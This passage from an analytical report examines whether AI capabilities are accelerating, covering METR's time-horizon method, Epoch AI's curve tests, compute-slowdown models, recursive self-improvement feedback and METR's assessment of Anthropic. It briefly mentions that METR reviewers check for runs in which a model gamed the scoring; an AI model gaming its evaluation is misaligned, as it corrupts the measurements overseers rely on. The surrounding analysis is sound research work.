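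Uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks doesn't explain the acceleration. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, counting them raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If the estimates were off by 10% in either direction, the doubling time would be between 118 and 144 days since 2023 and between 176 and 216 days since 2019, so the recent pace would still be faster.

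The reanalysis doesn't cover the choice of tasks or starting date. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether the people who timed the harder tasks for METR were more skilled than those who timed the easier ones. If they were, the harder tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR assumed. METR's estimates of recent models' horizons would then be too low, and the real doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

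### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

An acceleration that appears on several measures is less likely to be caused by METR's particular tasks. Epoch AI first looked for a single date when the pace of progress changed. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best score rose 90% faster after April 2024. METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, so reasoning models alone cannot explain a change on the ECI that began in April, unless the fitted date is several months off.

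Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the question more thoroughly in April 2026, with four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from *Time Horizon 1.1*
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, from school competition problems to research-level questions
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

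Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted constants. The METR score is the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means that the time horizon grows exponentially.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Constant doubling time |
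| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One constant doubling time for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | Two joined segments, or one line | At most one change of doubling time |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Doubling time shrinks, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Growth rate rises as a power of time |
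| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Horizon becomes infinite at t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For METR's horizons, it fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and measured the curve's prediction errors for later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and measured the errors again, repeating this until it reached the end of the data. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. Epoch AI chose that period in advance as a compromise between testing a real forecast and working with a short record.

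This is a stricter test of forecasting than the four-curve comparison in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which scored the curves by leaving out one piece of data at a time. Predicting a missing result from both earlier and later ones is easier than predicting the future.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. For example, if the time horizons of other models doubled every seven months, those of reasoning models would double every 2.3 to 3.5 months.

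Epoch AI checked whether its choice of models had produced the result. Companies now release models more often, which can make progress look faster in a list of record-breaking releases. So Epoch AI repeated the analysis with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with two daily series of the best available score. The main conclusions held in all four versions. It also dropped individual observations, or blocks of 10% of the daily data, to see whether a different curve would fit best. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the split, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate.

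WeirdML V2 was the only benchmark that showed no sign of acceleration, as a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools, unlike in the conditions companies have recently trained for. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

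The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training. They also cover many of the same models, so they are not independent confirmations. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. In November 2026, Naam added a possible example from inside OpenAI, though four months of data from one company are too few to establish a trend. Between June and October, the length of research task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

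### One step or continuing acceleration

Reasoning models can explain why the doubling time got shorter, even if doubling times don't keep shrinking. Growth may have switched once, when these models arrived, from a slower exponential to a faster one. On a logarithmic axis, the line would then be steeper but still straight. If growth keeps accelerating, as in the superexponential option in *AI 2027*, the line keeps getting steeper. Both patterns make today's doubling time shorter than the one from 2019 to 2023, so that comparison isn't enough to determine which is occurring.

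Only results from after a doubling time has shrunk can show that it has, and they need time to diverge from the earlier trend. The table compares two series that both start with a doubling time of four months. One keeps that doubling time, while each doubling in the other takes 10% less time than the last.

| Months after the change | Doublings at a constant four months | Doublings if each takes 10% less time | Ratio of the two levels |
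|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| 12 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 6 | 8.7 | 6.5 |

The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the central estimate. In the table, a gap that large appears only after 18 months. The first reasoning model was 19 months old when Epoch AI ran its test, so even fairly rapid continuing acceleration would only just have begun to exceed the uncertainty in a single measurement. An estimate based on several models is more precise, but the models would have to span most of that period. A slower acceleration, with doubling times that shrink by 3% instead of 10%, would take much longer to detect.

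By November 2026, 26 months after the first reasoning model, the two series would differ about elevenfold. That would be enough to distinguish them if METR had used the same tasks throughout. But its old tasks became unreliable above 16 hours, and the November estimate uses a new set. A steeper rise from the old estimates to the new one could come from faster progress in the models or from the change of tasks.

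A single surprising result can be weak evidence that doubling times have shrunk. In Cotra's figures for early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its estimated horizon. Taken at face value, these estimates imply a doubling time of about two months. But the low end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is about the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the data are also compatible with almost no growth between the two.

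The most useful evidence would come from running every leading reasoning model since 2024 on one set of tasks, with enough long tasks to measure the newest models and enough short ones for the oldest. Analysts could then estimate separate doubling times for the first and second halves of the period. The two should be about the same if the acceleration was a one-time change, but if doubling times are still shrinking, the second should be clearly shorter, and should stay so when analysts leave out any one model or group of tasks.

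## What a doubled time horizon measures

Running every leading model on the same set of tasks would show how fast time horizons double. But a model with a two-hour horizon could be much more capable than one with a one-hour horizon or only slightly more capable, and the gain might not carry over from METR's test to ordinary jobs.

### From human times to a single number

METR first times skilled professionals on each task, typically over about four attempts in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours, because two is twice one and four is twice two. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

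An AI model then attempts each task six times. A program scores every run, and reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the human time for the task, t, in minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the time horizon is

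t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

This curve has the same S shape as the growth curves in earlier sections, but its horizontal axis shows task length instead of date, and it implies no ceiling on progress. METR uses release dates only to plot the horizons, not to fit the curve, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

The table shows the curve for an invented model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6.

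| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The model completes just over three quarters of half-hour tasks and almost a quarter of eight-hour ones. Its 80% horizon is only 24 minutes. With a larger β, the success rate would fall more steeply around two hours, and the 50% and 80% horizons would be closer together.

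### A straight line and an exponential from the same results

If a singer goes up one semitone every second, a graph of the pitch in semitones is a straight line. Measured in hertz, the same notes rise exponentially, doubling every 12 seconds, because twelve semitones make an octave and each octave doubles the frequency. Any straight line y = a + bt becomes an exponential if we relabel each value y as 2^y.

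METR's formula contains such a relabelling. The ratio α/β is a score for the model, and the time horizon is 2 raised to that score. If the score rises by equal amounts each year, the horizon grows exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into human time. After they shifted and stretched the ability scale to fit the logarithms of METR's horizons, the two matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996.

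The ECI comes from a similar statistical method but reports the score without converting it into a time horizon. As Nguyen and Fithian note, this lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret. Progress on the ECI therefore looks like a roughly straight line, steeper since 2024, while time horizons on a linear axis curve sharply upward. The charts look different mostly because they use different units.

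Relabelling changes the size of the steps between models, but not which of two models scores higher or when models first reach a given level. The estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that step was larger than all earlier progress combined, but measured in doublings, it was less than a tenth of the way from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could. Lee rightly puts the word in quotation marks, because the tasks take people 5,400 times as long, but we can't infer from the data that difficulty is proportional to time.

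Hours are still a sensible unit for some purposes, such as an employer's estimate of what length of job an AI model can take over, because hours of work cost money. For that purpose, the exponential growth in time horizons is a real finding, provided that METR's tasks resemble the employer's.

### How small gains in reliability double the horizon

A simple model, which the philosopher Toby Ord discussed in 2025, shows how modest improvements can produce long horizons. Suppose a task consists of n steps, an AI gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of success is p^n. Setting it to one half gives the 50% horizon in steps:

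n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Reliability per step | Failures per 10,000 steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 50 | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When failures are rare, the 50% horizon is about 0.693 divided by the failure rate, so halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.5% doubles it, and the next doubling takes only another quarter of a percentage point. For the same AI, a graph of reliability would flatten out just below 100% while a graph of the horizon rose steeply.

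The horizon can even grow hyperbolically while the AI improves at a steady rate. If the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.2% in successive years, the horizon goes from 69 steps to 86, 115, 173 and 346. A year later the failure rate is zero and the horizon is infinite. This is how a time horizon could reach infinity without breaking any physical law, as *AI 2027* claims it can. But the last few errors may be harder to eliminate than this example assumes.

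An infinite horizon doesn't require perfection either. An AI that misunderstands half of all instructions but carries out the rest flawlessly, however long the job, succeeds half the time at every length. Its 50% horizon has no upper limit, yet it fails half of all one-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian exclude this case by assuming that success always falls as tasks get longer, but for an AI close to it, the horizon can still change enormously when success rates barely do. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, METR's formula gives a success rate of 52% on one-minute tasks and a horizon of 17 hours. Halving β raises the horizon to two years but barely changes the success rate on any task of ordinary length. A long 50% horizon is therefore easier to interpret alongside the 80% horizon, since this AI would not reach 80% success at any practical task length.

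Real AI models don't fail the way the constant-failure model assumes. If every step carried the same independent risk, six runs at a task with a 50% success rate would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Much of the risk must come from the particular task, which may require a skill the model lacks, and trying again won't help with that.

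### Where ten times as long is not much harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of the odds by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a curve, shared by all the models, that could rise steeply in some places and gently in others. The fitted curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Elsewhere it is close to a straight line.

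A flexible curve always fits the data it was fitted to better than a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian tested the predictions on tasks they had held back. They divided the tasks into 79 families of related ones, split the families into five groups, and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curve predicted results better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, although for most individual AI models the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

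The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and it moves some of them outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Two models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes have similar success rates on tasks of every length, so the nearly fourfold difference in horizon overstates how much they differ. For the strongest models, the new curve nearly matches METR's. The study therefore changes how we interpret the rise in horizons from the GPT-4 era much more than it changes the latest horizons.

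It also gives a reason for caution about much longer tasks. METR's earlier set had no tasks above 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in the same way beyond that. If there is a second flat stretch between a week and a month, horizons could jump with little improvement in the models. If the curve steepens there, horizons could stall while the models keep improving.

In some fields, how long a task takes people is only weakly related to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to extend the method to video understanding and a later study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, both of which found this. A time horizon in such a field could still be calculated in hours, but models with longer horizons would not reliably do better on longer tasks.

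### What METR warns against

The people METR times are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they don't know the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knows the code may finish much sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do what an experienced employee does in a working day. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

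Its tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can check the result. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

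Estimates for the most capable models are also uncertain because METR has too few hard tasks. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, spans a factor of 13, or more than a year of growth at METR's recent pace. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the length at which it fails half the time. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in METR's set, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours, the figure he remembered, to 8 or 20.

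Small numbers of tasks had been a problem before. In December 2025, the LessWrong writer shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that leading models' horizons had risen from one to four hours that year, a range in which METR's earlier set had just 14 tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add. Lee estimates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find a programmer willing to spend a month on it.

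### Tasks that need judgement

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks without a checkable answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America, which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

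The models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the best designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", but rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can clear METR's bar and still not be worth using. We can rank the two verbal grades but can't measure the distance between them, so we can't calculate a doubling time from them. Someone could describe the change as a small step or as crossing the threshold that matters.

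Models may do better on checkable tasks because companies have concentrated their training on them, as Epoch AI noted. METR has only a few judgement tasks, and most of the human times in its new set are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The results are good evidence that a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks doesn't apply to all research work, but they can't reliably show how fast the difference is shrinking.

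### Task data from OpenAI and Google

Naam tried to measure the difference between benchmarks and real work. He compared benchmark-based horizons with data OpenAI and Google published on tasks their own staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were too long by factors of 111 and 114.

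For the benchmark side of this comparison, Naam used horizons converted from ECI scores, not METR measurements. The ECI is roughly linear in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a few points in the conversion multiplies the hours. For example, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on 1 September. METR's November update, however, found horizons of up to 27 hours at only 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon has to be shorter than its 50% horizon. Under the constant-failure model, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of just under nine hours.

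Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are more believable than that estimate because they compare each company's data with the score of the matching model. The 26.7 hours are 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, so that horizon is 12 minutes. Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes. Multiplying either figure by 33 gives a benchmark horizon of six to nine hours, which is compatible with METR's results. Matching the models also answers one objection Naam lists, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies whose data he used.

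OpenAI's results look better at success rates near 50%. In October its agents, working without help, finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 23% for March. A 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours implies a 50% horizon of two to two and a half hours. The best public models have a 50% horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks, which is 11 to 13 times as long. This gap is still large, but much smaller than the gap at 80%.

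Impossible tasks, another objection on Naam's list, could explain much of that difference. Some of the jobs that researchers hand over may be impossible for anyone, perhaps because the instructions leave out something essential. Suppose 15% are impossible, and the AI gets each step of the others right 99.9% of the time. Its chance of success on a task of n steps is then 0.85 · 0.999^n. The impossible tasks lower the 50% horizon from 693 steps to 530, but they lower the 80% horizon from 223 to 61. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no AI could have an 80% horizon. METR designs its tasks to be solvable, so for a fair comparison we would need to know how often people succeed at the jobs in OpenAI's data.

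OpenAI and METR may also be measuring hours of work by different kinds of workers. If OpenAI's figures refer to its own researchers, who know the code, and those researchers work five times as fast as a newcomer, a job that takes them 12 minutes would count as an hour on METR's scale. Naam's ratio of 33 would then shrink to less than 7. The factor of five is illustrative, but METR's warning about new hires suggests a correction in this direction.

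Other details support Naam. OpenAI reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a single average horizon doesn't show how much success varies between kinds of work. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also required at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Naam is right that METR's chart greatly overstates how long a job these companies can hand to an AI and expect back finished. The size of the overstatement is uncertain and depends heavily on the success rate we require.

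### The level and the growth rate

An error in the level of time horizons has very different consequences from an error in their growth rate. If real-work horizons are always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, they lag by five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, but they grow just as fast. METR found something like this when it compared fields, whose horizons followed similar exponential trends at different levels.

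If real-work horizons also double more slowly, the gap widens without limit. Naam argues that OpenAI's data for June to October show this happening. Faisal adds that the gap to *AI 2027* has roughly tripled since June. Slow progress inside the companies can't fully explain that. METR's trend doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows 2.2-fold in four months, and the gap to it would have grown by only that much even if real-work horizons had not grown at all. The rest of the increase comes from the steeper curve in *AI 2027*.

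OpenAI's success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, but we can't turn that into a growth rate for the horizon without knowing how steeply success falls with task length. Under the constant-failure model, the horizon doubled about every 7.6 months, roughly the pace that METR originally reported. A logistic curve that also passes through an 80% horizon of 12 minutes is much flatter, so the same rise in success means a larger rise in the horizon. If the slope stayed the same throughout, the horizon doubled about every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest estimate.

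The mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers who see an agent succeed are likely to give it harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. If they instead gave it more of the jobs it does well, such as monitoring training runs, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the agent.

The range of doubling times, from 2.7 to 7.6 months, matters more for forecasts than most of the dispute over the level of the time horizon. An AI with a 2.5-hour time horizon needs six doublings to reach 160 hours, a month of full-time work. That would take 16 months at the faster pace and almost four years at the slower one.

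## What sustains the growth

Past growth alone isn't enough to predict whether time horizons will next double in 2.7 months or in 7.6, because that depends on what has driven the growth and whether it will continue. One explanation is that models have improved because companies have multiplied their computing power, spending and staff. If that is the only cause, doubling times will lengthen once companies can no longer expand at the old pace. Another explanation is feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Strong enough feedback would keep shortening doubling times even if companies bought no more chips and hired nobody.

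### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat compute as the only driver of progress. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute, C, times an algorithmic multiplier, A, which measures how much more developers get out of each operation thanks to better methods. Developers find better methods by running experiments, which need compute of their own, E:

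dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The constant λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the time horizon grows at the rate

s · (1 + λ/β) · g

where s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. As long as s, λ and β stay the same, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to g.

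Suppose compute has grown fivefold a year while horizons doubled every four months, and compute growth then drops to 2.5-fold a year. The growth rate is the logarithm of the yearly factor, so it falls from ln 5, or 1.61, to ln 2.5, or 0.92. The doubling time for horizons lengthens by a factor of 1.76, the ratio of the two rates, to about seven months. Halving the growth rate, rather than the yearly factor, would require compute growth to drop to 2.24-fold a year, the square root of 5, and the doubling time would become eight months.

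The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, while the computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At those rates, the largest training run's share of that computing power doubles each year. If the share were 1% today, it would reach 100% in less than seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute. On logarithmic axes, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in horizons within the groups of results, and for 95% after a correction for models that used their compute inefficiently. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling training compute multiplies the horizon by about 1.37.

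This test supports the link between training compute and horizons, but it doesn't show that algorithms improve because of experimental compute. If λ/β is 0.95, as estimated for OpenAI, algorithms account for almost half of the horizon's growth in the model, so almost half of any predicted slowdown depends on that second, untested link. We can't test it with the historical record either, because compute, staff and revenue have all grown roughly exponentially, and horizons would look proportional to any of them.

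Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers' labour contributes to algorithms. If staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute lowers the growth rate of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Effective research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to offset a drop in compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold. No company can hire that fast for long, but AI systems that do research might make up the difference.

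Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which compute grows at roughly its past pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. They forecast that a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% success, it would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

The more doublings remain when the slowdown starts, the longer the delay. If the doubling time lengthens from four months to seven, each remaining doubling adds three months. Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delay further. When Whitfill and colleagues let s fall as compute grows, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success rose from two years to seven.

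The projected dates assume the original seven-month doubling time. Since then, the best public models have reached a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks. A one-month horizon, about 160 working hours, is 2.6 doublings away, or a little over nine months at METR's latest pace. Models could therefore pass that milestone before the projected slowdown begins, in which case the slowdown would delay only longer horizons.

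### Limits on spending and one-time shifts of compute

Companies can add compute only as fast as they can pay for it and find sites and power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, though Anthropic's has grown faster. Investors rather than customers still fund most of these companies' spending, so it could slow abruptly if investors changed their minds. Growth is also limited by local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years.

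Even willing investors would eventually run out of money. A yearly budget of $100 billion that tripled every year would pass $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, in a little over six years. Cheaper chips let compute grow faster than spending, which delays this limit but doesn't remove it.

A company can temporarily escape these limits by moving compute to where it helps most. Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Suppose a company's total training compute grows fivefold a year, and over two years the company raises the share it uses for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 1,250-fold in two years, or about 35-fold a year. After that, moving the other half to reinforcement learning would double its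 compute only once, so its long-run growth falls back to fivefold a year. If horizons had depended on reinforcement learning compute alone and doubled every four months during the shift, they would double about every nine months afterwards.

This could explain why Epoch AI found that reasoning models sped up progress, without any lasting change in the growth of inputs. It also implies that the pace will eventually drop.

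Other shifts have a similar limit. In 2024, according to an estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Moving all of it to final training runs would give those runs ten times as much compute, but that could happen only once and would leave none for experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of research compute it used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and it can't keep growing at that rate for long.

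### When feedback keeps shortening doubling times

Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would accelerate without any growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to train an AI system of the same ability. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to the effort to find better algorithms. But each improvement uses up an idea, and the next one tends to be harder to find.

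We can multiply three numbers to get the strength of this loop, G:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%
- the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%

If G is above 1, each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires, and growth speeds up. Growth is hyperbolic, with a positive ε in the earlier equation, for as long as G stays above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same threshold with a "recursive reproduction number", by analogy with epidemics, which spread when each case causes more than one new case. Whether an AI system crosses the threshold depends on the balance between effort added and effort required, rather than on its level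 of intelligence.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. Efficiency therefore keeps growing at the same rate only if research effort doubles each time efficiency does. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For feedback alone to sustain the growth, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

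Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes G a little under 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, and the real figure may be lower still because human labour is only one part of research effort. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point has been growing, so the latest points could already be worth more than 15%.

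### A faster pace that stops accelerating

Suppose AI doubles research effort once, and effort then grows at its old rate. Algorithms improve faster at first, but researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and progress gradually returns to its old pace. With a return to research of 1, efficiency ends up twice as high as it would otherwise be. If efficiency normally triples every year, it stays about seven and a half months ahead of its original trend, with the same doubling time as before.

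If G stays constant below 1 and outside inputs keep growing steadily, capability progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − G) times the pace it would have without feedback. Pace here means points per year on an index like the ECI, so a constant pace corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute.

| Strength of the loop, G | Long-run pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0 | the same |
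| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

A company whose pace of progress has doubled because of AI might therefore have a G of only 0.5. Its doubling time would have halved and would then stay constant. With a G of 1.1, the pace would also double at some point, but it would then keep rising to something much faster. We can't distinguish these cases with one measurement of the pace. We need to know whether it is still rising, and whether the rise is slowing.

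### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, looked for this kind of feedback inside a company. METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

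The main published evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, progress was 1.4 times as fast. As Bot Mutiny explains, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress at the time, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, the acceleration was smaller than it appears.

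Epoch AI estimates that progress on the ECI had already sped up by 90% by about the time the baseline starts. A further doubling would be a second acceleration, which is hard to explain by the arrival of reasoning models alone. The public evidence for it is weaker than the internal evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had estimated that this jump amounted to six months of progress in two. The internal models make a single jump less plausible, and they helped raise the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9.

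Time horizons don't show a matching change. On METR's January tasks, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a period close to the baseline. Twice that pace would mean doubling every six or seven weeks, but METR's November estimate of the doubling time for public models is 3.6 months. The two results may still be compatible, because the 89-day figure probably overstates the earlier pace, METR has changed its tasks, and the horizons cover public models from several companies.

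METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. This is evidence against a strict version of the compute model, in which horizons grow faster only if compute does. It doesn't rule out faster growth in experimental compute or a one-time shift of compute between uses. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

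Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

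METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report Anthropic published in August, agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress, but understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. According to Chan and Huamani, Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that this might soon change.

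### How much research labour a doubling requires

If AI has doubled the pace of capability progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If each contributed half of the old pace and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

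Better algorithms require both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the square root of their product. With the same compute, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour.

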